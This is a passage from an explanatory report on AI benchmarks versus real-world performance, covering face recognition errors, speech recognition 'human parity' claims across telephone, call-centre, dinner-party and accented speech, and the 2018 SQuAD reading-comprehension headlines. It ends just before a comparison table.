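Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed to review its earlier cases. It also agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or a line-up that followed directly from one. These rules change how the police use the algorithm, where most of the avoidable mistakes occurred, but not the algorithm itself.

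### The industry's reply and the best algorithms

Companies that sell face recognition say critics judge it by its weakest products. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, pointed out that on mugshots in NIST's study, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. This is true, but 1% is a very loose standard for a search, because it would mean about 10,000 false matches in a gallery of a million faces.

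Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* reports that in NIST's June 2023 test, the company's algorithm missed fewer than 0.65% of genuine matches in every demographic group, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Paravision chose which results to advertise, but the test was independent. The results are far better than Megvii's 66% in 2015, though the two tests used different photographs.

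NIST's other results also show large improvements. Grother tested four algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. He also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people. The 2026 algorithms ranked it first even when he searched with a full-profile picture taken a decade later. One man's photographs are a small sample, but such a search would have failed when LFW came out.

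Grother says a search with a leading recent algorithm will always succeed if the right person is in the gallery (the set of photos being searched), the pictures are good enough and weren't taken too many years apart, and nobody has manipulated them. He adds exceptions for twins, covered faces and demographic differences, among others. A detective with a still from a shop's camera often can't meet these conditions, and usually can't know whether the culprit is in the gallery.

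Current software still produces more false matches for some groups than for others. Grother showed results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, with its threshold set for an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. When the algorithm compared men aged 20 to 35 from the same country with each other, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for Poland and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. At those rates, searching a gallery of 10,000 such men for someone who wasn't in it would produce an average of 0.4 false matches for Poland and more than six for Ghana.

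These results come from one algorithm, and the most equitable ones presumably do better. But the results show why a buyer can trust an overall rate too much. That rate includes many comparisons between people who look nothing alike, as LFW's random pairs did.

### Police systems in 2025

The best algorithm in NIST's tests is of little help if the police use a different one. In December 2025 the UK's Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm that British police used to search the Police National Database. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the set of photos being searched produced a false match for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The Home Office said it had bought a newer algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups. This supports the industry's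 point about the best products, but also shows how long an older one can stay in use.

Good software wouldn't prevent every mistake like the one that led to Williams's arrest. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people after a face recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. That is tiny compared with the number of searches, but it includes only cases that became public, and many departments don't tell suspects they used the software.

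Before the new algorithm arrived, British police chiefs learned of the differences and greatly reduced them by raising the threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, according to documents that the Guardian reported on in December 2025. Police forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the chiefs lowered the threshold.

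## Speech recognition: human parity on telephone calls, errors elsewhere

In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported that their speech recognition system had matched professional transcribers on a well-known set of recorded telephone calls. Over the next few years, other researchers tested speech recognition on call-centre recordings, interviews and dinner parties, and measured error rates from about 15% to more than 70%. Companies kept using the technology throughout. It has since become much better with unfamiliar recordings, though distant speech in a noisy room is still hard to transcribe.

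### Word error rate and the test calls

The usual score is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program compares the software's transcript with a reference transcript, which people have prepared carefully and which counts as correct:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / (words in the reference transcript)

Suppose someone says "do not tell my sister about the party on Friday" and the software writes "do tell my sister about a party on this Friday". It has deleted "not", substituted "a" for "the" and inserted "this", so the word error rate (WER) is 3/10, or 30%. The missing "not" reverses the meaning, but it counts no more than either of the other mistakes. Software that inserts many extra words can have a WER above 100%.

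Microsoft used a test from 2000 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has two parts, each with 40 speakers and about 21,000 words. In the Switchboard part, pairs of strangers discuss a topic assigned by the organisers. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Both are much harder to transcribe than the newspaper articles read aloud in some earlier tests, because people on the telephone hesitate, correct themselves and pronounce words unclearly.

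Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported these error rates for Microsoft's system and for professional transcribers:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |

The system combined several neural networks of two main types. Acoustic models estimated which speech sounds were in the recording, and language models estimated which words were likely to come next. An acoustic model can't distinguish "eight" from "ate", for example, but a language model will rate "eight" as more likely after "see you at".

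On Switchboard, the system's lead of 0.1 percentage points is about 21 words out of 21,400. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), a follow-up by two members of the same team, found no statistically significant difference between the system and the transcribers. The results therefore support the claim that the system matched these transcribers, but not that it was better.

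### Two human scores for the same calls

Before 2016, researchers often said that people transcribed such calls with a WER of about 4%. Xiong and colleagues traced this figure to a "personal communication" with no published data, so they measured human WER themselves.

Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings to a transcription company every week. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. One week, the researchers added the test calls to the recordings without comment. The transcribers received the same short pieces of audio as the software, each with only one side of the conversation. Xiong and colleagues present the result as the error rate of professionals doing their everyday work.

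IBM, which was competing with Microsoft on the same test, thought 5.9% looked high. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes how IBM asked the transcription company Appen to transcribe the calls again. Appen chose transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three of them transcribed all the calls separately, taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio, and a fourth checked their transcripts.

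| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Appen's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Appen's second | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Appen's third | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used the best transcriber's score as its human baseline and concluded that software had not yet reached parity. Picking the best of three people after seeing their scores overstates human accuracy, just as picking the best of many models overstates a model's accuracy, but the effect is small here. Even the third transcriber had a lower error rate than Microsoft's transcribers on both parts of the test.

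The choice of human baseline hardly matters on Switchboard, because IBM's system falls within the range of the three transcribers, but it determines whether the systems match people on CallHome. There, Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers, while IBM's system, though more accurate than Microsoft's, made about 50% more errors than Appen's best transcriber.

Much of the difference between the two human scores on CallHome comes from small words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They missed "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, against 20 and 18 for Appen's best transcriber. People paid to work quickly may skip a repeated "I" because readers won't want it. Stolcke and Droppo add that Appen's transcribers could apparently listen to the whole conversation, which would help with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking.

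Stolcke and Droppo also note that the human error rate could fall further if more people transcribed each call or discussed their disagreements, and they ask how much of this effort a human benchmark should include. That depends on the use. Microsoft's figure suits a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service, because it measures roughly what the company is paying for now. IBM's is the better comparison for anyone who wants to know whether software can follow a family conversation as well as a careful listener.

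The software and the human transcribers made similar kinds of mistakes. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors, most of whom knew something about speech technology, pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which was the human one. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 tries, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The main difference was that the software often confused "uh", which a speaker uses to hold the floor, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on. People rarely made this mistake.

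### Speakers who were also in the training data

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the test appear in the recordings that researchers use for training, some of them in as many as eight conversations. A model can learn particular voices, so it may do better on these speakers than on new ones. Stolcke and Droppo suspect that NIST overlooked the overlap when it selected the calls.

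They checked by looking at the four speakers who were not in the training data:

| | The 36 familiar speakers | The four new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 6.0% | 7.7% |

Both the system and the transcribers did worse on the new speakers, by almost exactly the same proportion. The transcribers hadn't trained on anyone's voice, so the four new speakers were probably harder to understand. This is good evidence against the idea that familiar voices explain most of the system's success, but four speakers are too few to rule out a smaller advantage.

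The overlap also can't explain the poor results on CallHome. IBM trained its acoustic models on almost 2,000 hours of calls, mainly between strangers, and only 15 hours of CallHome recordings. Saon and colleagues think this mismatch is one reason IBM's system lost more accuracy than expert transcribers did when moving from the other part of the test to CallHome.

Adaptive overfitting was also possible, since researchers had been tuning systems on these calls for well over a decade. Saon and colleagues therefore tried their models on four other sets of calls, which came from tests held a few years after the 2000 one and had hardly been used in ten years. Improvements to one network had cut its WER on Switchboard from 8.0% to 7.2%, a relative reduction of 10%. On the four other sets, the same improvements cut it by 8% to 12%. The gains therefore carried over to other calls, as ImageNet classifiers'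 gains did to new photographs. But the network's WER on those four sets was still around 10%, so the Switchboard calls behind the headline figure were unusually easy.

### Mistakes in the reference transcripts

Mistakes in the reference transcripts start to matter at error rates near 5%. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to check the Switchboard references. Most of the corrections concerned contractions. NIST's software had expanded every "I'm" to "I am", so a program that got that one word wrong could be counted as making two errors.

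The team also stopped penalising programs for leaving out sounds such as "uh-huh". With both changes, the error rates of four commercial services fell from between 8% and 12% to between 4.5% and 9.7%. The error rate of a newer IBM research system fell from 4.6% to 2.3%, compared with 4.3% for the best human transcription service tested. The linguist had been allowed to consult the human services' transcripts but not the software's, so any bias from this would have favoured the human services.

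By 2022, the research system was more accurate than paid transcribers on these calls, although it had the advantage of receiving audio already cut into short pieces. Microsoft's commercial service didn't have this advantage in the main comparison, and its WER was 4.5%. It cost 3.3 cents a minute, compared with $2.75 for the best human service.

People left out more words than the commercial services did, but they still had one advantage. About 97% of the words they wrote were correct, compared with 93% to 96% for the software.

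### Call-centre recordings

*WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial systems on 50 call-centre conversations about travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecommunications, and on both parts of the NIST test.

| | Switchboard | CallHome | Call-centre calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| System 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
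| System 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

The best published result on Switchboard was then about 5%, so these systems made twice as many errors on the same recordings. Szymański and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers usually cut the audio by hand into separate stretches of speech, but these systems received five minutes at a time and had to detect the speech themselves. Research systems also use language models fitted to the kind of conversation in the test, while a commercial system has to serve every customer.

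Faria and colleagues' later results suggest that cutting the audio explains only a little. When they gave four commercial services the pre-cut version of Switchboard, error rates fell by at most 1.3 points, and one service's rate hardly changed.

The systems did only slightly worse on the call-centre recordings than on CallHome. The CallHome results would have given a buyer a fair idea of what to expect, but publicity about human parity usually quoted the lower Switchboard error rate.

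The WER also varied between businesses. It was 21% to 22% on calls about bookings and 14% to 17% on calls to one of the insurers. Szymański and colleagues think this is because booking calls contain more dates, times, prices and names, which are also the words a travel company most needs to get right.

The study is hard to check. Most of the researchers worked for Avaya, a company that sells call-centre technology, and for legal reasons they could not release the recordings or name the three systems. The recordings contain only 2.2 hours of speech. But Faria and colleagues, using the original scoring rules, found error rates of 8% to 12% on Switchboard, which closely match the study's results.

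Call-centre customers are harder to transcribe than people giving orders to a device because they are talking to another person. Szymański and colleagues note that people who know they are addressing a machine tend to use short, well-formed sentences. A voice assistant could therefore work well in 2020 even though similar software was bad at transcribing a conversation between two people.

### Dinner parties and distant microphones

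Far-field speech, recorded at a distance from the microphone with echo and background noise, is harder still to recognise. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) introduced a contest on it, known as CHiME-5. The organisers recorded 20 dinner parties in real homes. At each party, four friends cooked, ate and then talked, for at least two hours in all. Six devices around the home, each with four microphones, recorded them. The guests also wore small microphones near their ears, and the organisers used those recordings to make the reference transcripts.

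The organisers supplied a baseline system for contestants to improve on. Kanda, Boeddeker and colleagues (*Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend*, 2019) give its WER on the final test as 73.3%. The best entry reached 46.1%, and Kanda and colleagues later reduced this to 41.6%. The organisers gave all of these systems the times when each person started and stopped speaking, which a product in someone's kitchen wouldn't have.

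Distance was a large part of the difficulty. On the parties set aside for development, the baseline had a WER of 81.3% with the distant microphones and 47.9% with the worn ones. Even 47.9% is very high, because a microphone by the ear still picks up friends interrupting each other and the noise of washing-up.

The contest allowed only 40 hours of training recordings, which could also have caused the high error rates. Kanda and colleagues tested this with an acoustic model trained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. The model had once held the record on the LibriSpeech test, but its WER on the development parties was 62.1%. Their own model, trained on the contest's 40 hours of dinner parties, reached 45.1%, and the contest's simpler baseline model also did better than the audiobook model. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to use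 the audiobooks, such as training on them first and on the parties afterwards.

### Error rates for Black and white speakers

The dinner parties were an extreme test, but commercial systems also made many errors on fairly clean recordings of one person at a time. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They removed noisy recordings and passages where people interrupted each other, then matched 2,141 short clips from each group by clip length and the speaker's age and sex.

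The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system had a large gap:

| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, the most accurate | 27% | 15% |
| Apple, the least accurate | 45% | 23% |
| Average of all five | 35% | 19% |

The averages understate how much less useful the transcripts were for Black speakers. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the clips from Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. Black men had the highest average WER, 41%.

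To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues examined word choice and pronunciation separately. The systems' vocabularies covered at least 98% of the words each group used. Publicly available language models, which probably resemble those in the commercial systems, were slightly better at predicting the Black speakers' words, so neither vocabulary coverage nor word prediction can explain the gap.

The researchers then found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said. The error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers. Because the words were identical, the difference must come from how they sounded, such as their pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the companies had too few recordings of Black speakers in their training data.

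All the white speakers in the study lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap could be regional. But Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, had a median WER of 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used the most of these features, the median was 38%. This suggests that the systems had trouble with the dialect, and that error rates varied too widely among Black speakers for a single average to describe them well.

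Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that speech recognition failures also harmed African American users and made them feel othered.

### Whisper and varied training data

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that transcribed unfamiliar recordings much better. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). The audio covered many kinds of speaker, room and microphone, and 96 languages besides English. Some transcripts were poor, so the team wrote filters to remove the worst, including those produced by other speech recognition software.

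In 2015, a speech recognition system had a word error rate of 5.3% on the clean part of the LibriSpeech benchmark, compared with 5.8% for people. By 2021, the record was 1.4%. Yet models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings.

Radford and colleagues argue that the LibriSpeech benchmark measures different abilities in people and in software. A person's score shows how well they handle recordings they haven't practised on, whereas the software has usually trained on hundreds of hours of the same kind of audiobook, so its score shows only how well it handles more of them.

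"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" tested Whisper without training it on any benchmark's own recordings. The paper compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on LibriSpeech that matched Whisper's score on the clean LibriSpeech test.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
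| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with Black speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| CHiME-6, a later version of the dinner-party test | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Across the 13 other sets of recordings, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. In the terms used for ImageNet classifiers, it had high effective robustness. Even the smallest Whisper model did about as well on the other recordings as the best model trained on LibriSpeech, although its 6.7% error rate on LibriSpeech made it look far worse.

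Switchboard scores could have misled a buyer in the same way. Microsoft's system had trained on about 2,000 hours of similar telephone calls, and its 5.8% error rate makes Whisper's 13.8%, reported six years later, look poor even allowing for different scoring rules.

Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. Four human transcription services were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. A fifth service, whose transcribers had help from a computer, was 1.15 points more accurate. This is stronger evidence of near-human accuracy than the Switchboard result, because the recordings were varied and Whisper was not specially prepared for them. However, 25 recordings is a small sample.

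More training data helped a great deal at first and then much less. A medium-sized Whisper model trained on about 3,400 hours of audio had an average WER of 30.5% on English recordings. Training on 54,000 hours reduced this to 10.9%, but using all 680,000 hours reduced it only to 9.9%. These experiments don't separate the effect of the amount of audio from that of its variety, because each smaller set was sampled from the same mixture. The failure of the model trained on audiobooks to transcribe dinner parties accurately suggests that variety mattered a lot, as it did for CLIP's success with photographs.

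Before computing the WER, the team removed harmless differences in spelling and formatting. They wrote the rules for this by looking for cases where the usual scoring had unfairly penalised Whisper, and they acknowledge that the rules might favour Whisper's style.

### Distant speech in 2026

The best systems now perform similarly on speech recorded close to the microphone, but they differ on distant speech. For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading English sentences in a room without echoes, then used a simulator to add the echoes and background noise of 14 furnished rooms, including offices, classrooms and restaurants. Every condition uses the same sentences and voices, so a difference in WER should come from the sound of the room. The team keeps the recordings secret so that developers can't train on them.

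The table gives results for the 15 leading systems on the benchmark's leaderboard, all of them publicly released models.

| Condition | Average WER | Best to worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone | 4.4% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| Distant, little noise | 10.1% | 6.7% to 15.1% |
| Distant, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9% to 29.5% |
| Distant, heavy noise | 41.3% | 28.4% to 57.0% |

In heavy noise, the speech had about 0.6 to 4 times the energy of the noise. The best and worst systems were within two points of each other on close speech but nearly 30 points apart in heavy noise. When the speaker also walked around the room, the average WER rose by another one to three points.

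Two of the smallest Whisper models, which were not among the leading 15, had WERs of 117% and 137% in heavy noise. During stretches with little or no speech, they produced repeated phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. These errors were more serious than misheard words because an invented sentence may look normal, while a reader can usually spot a garbled word.

The simulated rooms are a reasonable substitute for real ones, as far as anyone has checked. In one real office, the systems averaged 29.0% with measured echoes and 27.7% with simulated ones. This is a narrow test, and the lead researchers had an interest in the result because they work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator.

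FFASR may overstate errors in real use because it gives each system a single channel of audio, while a smart speaker or meeting-room device may have several microphones. On the dinner-party recordings, Kanda and colleagues reduced one system's WER from 58.1% to 46.5% by using all six recording devices instead of one. But FFASR may also understate errors, because its speakers read prepared sentences one at a time, which is easier to transcribe than friends interrupting each other.

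The leaderboard also excludes commercial systems that run only on their owners' computers, because testing them would mean sending out the secret recordings. Some of those systems may do better than 41.3%. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it can't show how many of the errors a careful listener would also have made.

### Accents and dictation in 2026

In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services on unscripted speech from YouTube. They collected ten hours of speech for each of six English accents and tried 15 systems. The table shows the lowest word error rate (WER) from any system and the results for Microsoft's Azure and Google's Chirp 3.

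| Accent | Best of 15 systems | Azure | Chirp 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0% | 33.0% | 8.1% |
| Filipino | 10.8% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| Japanese | 15.3% | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| Scottish | 23.7% | 28.2% | 31.3% |

Even the best system got almost a quarter of the words wrong for Scottish speakers. The ranking of the services also changed with the accent. Azure had four times Chirp 3's error rate on Indian English but did slightly better than Chirp 3 on Scottish English, so a company would need to test the services on its own customers' speech.

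The videos differ in subject and sound quality as well as accent, so the table can't show how much harder a Scottish accent is in itself. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, and its models had the best score on all six accents.

The benchmark also shows that systems make fewer errors on speech read aloud. In Indonesian, the best WER was 2.9% on an older test of read sentences and 14.9% on the benchmark's YouTube speech. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), from the voice technology company Hume AI, likewise reports that accents, emotion, background noise and conversation cause errors that tests on clean speech miss.

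Dictation should be one of the easier uses, because one person speaks close to a microphone and knows that software will transcribe the speech. The most comparable result in FFASR is the 4.4% error rate for near speech, or about four mistakes in a 100-word message. Thirteen of the 15 speakers were not native English speakers, so the result doesn't depend on a standard accent.

Doctors and lawyers who dictate also need the software to get technical terms right, but an ordinary word error rate counts a mistake in a drug's name the same as a missing "the". Tu and colleagues scored technical terms separately, and Azure's error rate on them was about 15% in medicine and 18% in law. The recordings were YouTube videos, and a doctor dictating slowly in a quiet office might get better results.

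## Reading comprehension: the SQuAD human score and the 2018 headlines

In January 2018 Alibaba and Microsoft each announced that a program had scored higher than people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading test made up of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Several news outlets reported that computers could read better than humans. The human score came from low-paid online workers, who were scored more strictly than the programs. When researchers later collected the same kind of questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, programs scored 14 to 17 points lower on average, while trained people scored about three points lower. The technology was still useful, and in 2019 Google added BERT, a model that had set a record on SQuAD, to its search engine.

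### Marking an answer in a paragraph

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD from 536 articles, picked at random from the 10,000 highest-ranked in English Wikipedia. They paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about the articles. Each worker wrote up to five questions on a paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers asked workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting, because a program could answer a question just by matching words if it repeated the paragraph's wording.

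A program is given a paragraph and a question, and must answer with a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. In an example from a Stanford University course handout, the question is "Why was Tesla returned to Gospic?" According to the paragraph, the inventor Nikola Tesla was returned under police guard for not having a residence permit, and the reference answer is "not having a residence permit".

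SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of questions for which the program's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × (words shared with the reference) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose a program answers "for not having a residence permit". Not counting the "a", its answer has five words, including all four in the reference answer. Its F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 4), or 89%, but its exact-match score is zero. If a question has several reference answers, the program gets its highest score against any of them.

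### One worker's answer as the human baseline

Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to every test question from other workers. They calculated the human score by scoring the second answer to each question against the others, but a program's answer could match any of the answers, including the second.

Suppose the first and third workers answer the Tesla question with "not having a residence permit", and the second with "for not having a residence permit". The second worker scores zero on exact match and 89% on F1. A program that gives the same answer as the second worker scores 100% on both, because that answer is one of the references the program is scored against.

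A program can also learn which wording workers usually choose. Imagine that every question has two equally good answers, one short and one long. Each worker independently chooses the short one 70% of the time, and everyone understands every paragraph perfectly. A worker marked against two others will then have an exact match of

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 79%

The first term covers workers who choose the short answer. They fail to match only if both other workers choose the long one. The second term covers workers who choose the long answer.

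| Reader in this invented example | References | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | Two other workers | 79% |
| A worker | Three other workers | 88% |
| A program that always gives the short answer | Three workers | 97% |

The program beats the human score by 18 points, but its comprehension is no better. Half of the lead comes from being scored against an extra reference answer, and the other half comes from matching the workers' habits.

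When workers disagreed, it was mostly about how much of a phrase to include in the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Human F1 was about 94% when the answer was a date, which has a clear start and end, but only 82% when it was a verb phrase.

Some questions were unclear. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes one about the home of the Scottish Parliament, which one worker answered with "Edinburgh" and two others with "Scottish Parliament building". "Edinburgh" is a reasonable answer, but its F1 is zero because it shares no words with the others' answer.

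The workers also had little reason to try hard. They were paid $9 an hour, and the recommended pace was five questions every two minutes, which came to 24 seconds and six cents a question. Nobody told them how well they were doing.

### Why the human score rose from 77.0 to 82.304

The 2016 paper reported human scores of 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rajpurkar, April 2017) described the same method of scoring people but reported 82.3% and 91.2%, without explaining the change.

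A new version of the dataset probably explains the difference. The paper reported results for version 1.0, while Stanford University's leaderboard lists human scores of 82.304% and 91.221% for version 1.1. According to Miller and colleagues, who later repeated the procedure to make new tests, the cleaning for version 1.1 made the spacing of answers consistent, removed malformed answers, and dropped articles that had too few questions left. If a worker's highlighting had cut off the first letter of a word, for example, the answer would have matched nobody else's. Removing such answers would raise the human score, but it isn't clear how much of the increase came from each change.

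The cleaning apparently helped people more than programs. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that a program with an F1 of 70.3% on version 1.1 had similar results on version 1.0, whereas the human F1 rose by more than four points after the cleaning. The higher human score also delayed the point at which programs could be said to outperform people. A program with an exact match of 79% would have beaten the 2016 human score but not the 2017 one.

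### The announcements of January 2018

R-NET, a program Microsoft submitted on 3 January 2018, had an exact match score of 82.650%. Alibaba's program scored 82.44% on 11 January. Both companies claimed to be first, and Alibaba said Microsoft's result had become final a day after its own.

On the test's 9,533 questions, Alibaba's program beat the human score by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. On a test of this size, chance can move a score by about 0.8 percentage points either way, more than twice Microsoft's lead.

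People were also still ahead on F1, with 91.2% against 88.6% for Alibaba's program. The two scores together give an idea of how bad the mistakes were. An exact match always has an F1 of 100%, so the average F1 on the remaining questions is

(F1 − exact match) / (100% − exact match)

Among answers that didn't match a reference exactly, the average F1 was about 50% for people and 35% for Alibaba's program. People's inexact answers still tended to overlap with the reference, as they would if people had found the right place in the paragraph but highlighted an extra word. The program's inexact answers were more often far from the reference. Programs didn't pass the human F1 until September 2018, when another Microsoft system reached 91.7%.

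The companies said little about any of this in their announcements. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, called the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension", according to *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* on Alizila, the company's news site. He also said the technology could reduce the need for people in customer service and in answering patients' medical questions. Microsoft said its program could answer questions about a document "as well as a person". Its spokesman Andrew Pickup more modestly called such tests "useful benchmarks", Lee (2018) reported in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*.

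The headlines went further. Fortune ran "Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do" (2018), and Newsweek ran "Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". Boyd, of the University of Houston, later cited the Newsweek headline in a talk arguing that such programs didn't comprehend anything.

Researchers, including some of SQuAD's creators, quickly corrected the headlines. Rajpurkar told reporters there was still "actually quite a big jump" before machines could truly read, according to Valley News. Full Fact quoted another of SQuAD's creators, who said that even elementary school reading tests were harder. It also quoted Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, who explained that the human score was meant to check the dataset's quality, not to measure people's abilities.

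Other experts objected to what the test left out. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told reporters that small changes to a paragraph could make these systems behave very badly. Stephen Merity, a researcher at Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said it was "madness" to call it superhuman. He pointed out that the programs couldn't indicate when a paragraph didn't contain the answer. Researchers had already tested the first weakness and published a test of the second within months.

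### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial examples for evaluating reading comprehension systems*, added a sentence to each SQuAD paragraph that resembled the question but didn't change the right answer or confuse people. When asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading program correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a different, made-up game, the program answered Jeff Dean.

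The average F1 of the published programs tested fell from 75% to 36%. The programs had apparently learned the shortcut of looking for a phrase of the right type near words that resembled the question. If a question begins with "who", for example, a program can look for a person's name in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. This works well on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs because they rarely contain a second sentence that fits the question almost as well.

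Jia and Liang's test showed that a program could score well on SQuAD without checking whether a sentence answered the question. It didn't show how often a program would fail in use, since few documents contain sentences written to mislead it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) also note in *Know What You Don't Know* that programs trained on similar examples were no longer easy to fool this way.

### Questions with no answer

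In SQuAD, every question's answer appeared in its paragraph, so a program only had to find the most likely span of text. A real document may not contain the answer to a reader's question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang therefore paid workers to write 53,775 questions that couldn't be answered from the paragraphs, and combined them with the old questions to make SQuAD 2.0.

Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer in the paragraph. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A program that looks for the name of a law near the date will choose the Bald Eagle Protection Act, but the right response is to give no answer.

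| | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| The best program tested | 85.8% | 66.3% |
| A program that never answers | 0% | 48.9% |

The program's training data had included unanswerable questions, so the new type of question was not unfamiliar. It still scored only 17 points higher than a program that left every question unanswered.

Some of the gap between people and the program on SQuAD 2.0 came from scoring people more generously. The researchers took a majority vote of about five workers on each question. They acknowledged that the old method, which used a single worker, had probably underestimated human accuracy. The human baselines for the two versions of SQuAD are therefore not directly comparable.

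On Stanford's leaderboard, a combination of models based on BERT passed both human scores on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, less than a year after the test came out. Merity was right about the programs of January 2018, but researchers could fix the problem he described once they had training data for it.

### The same questions about newspapers, Reddit and product reviews

Miller and colleagues ran a fairer test of how programs would do on ordinary text. They collected new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and had workers write questions using nearly the same instructions, website and pay as for SQuAD. Nobody wrote the questions to fool a program. Each of the four new tests had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions, and the researchers ran more than 100 programs from the SQuAD leaderboard on them.

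They also set a stronger human baseline by taking the tests themselves. Each first practised on 500 SQuAD questions and compared their answers with the references, which taught them how much detail the references usually included. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each test. On the original SQuAD, their average F1 was 95.1%, compared with 91.2% for the crowdworkers. As with the telephone transcribers whom IBM and Microsoft hired, more careful people set a higher standard. The two groups answered different SQuAD questions, though, which may explain some of the difference.

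The table shows how many F1 points each group lost when moving from the original SQuAD to the new passages.

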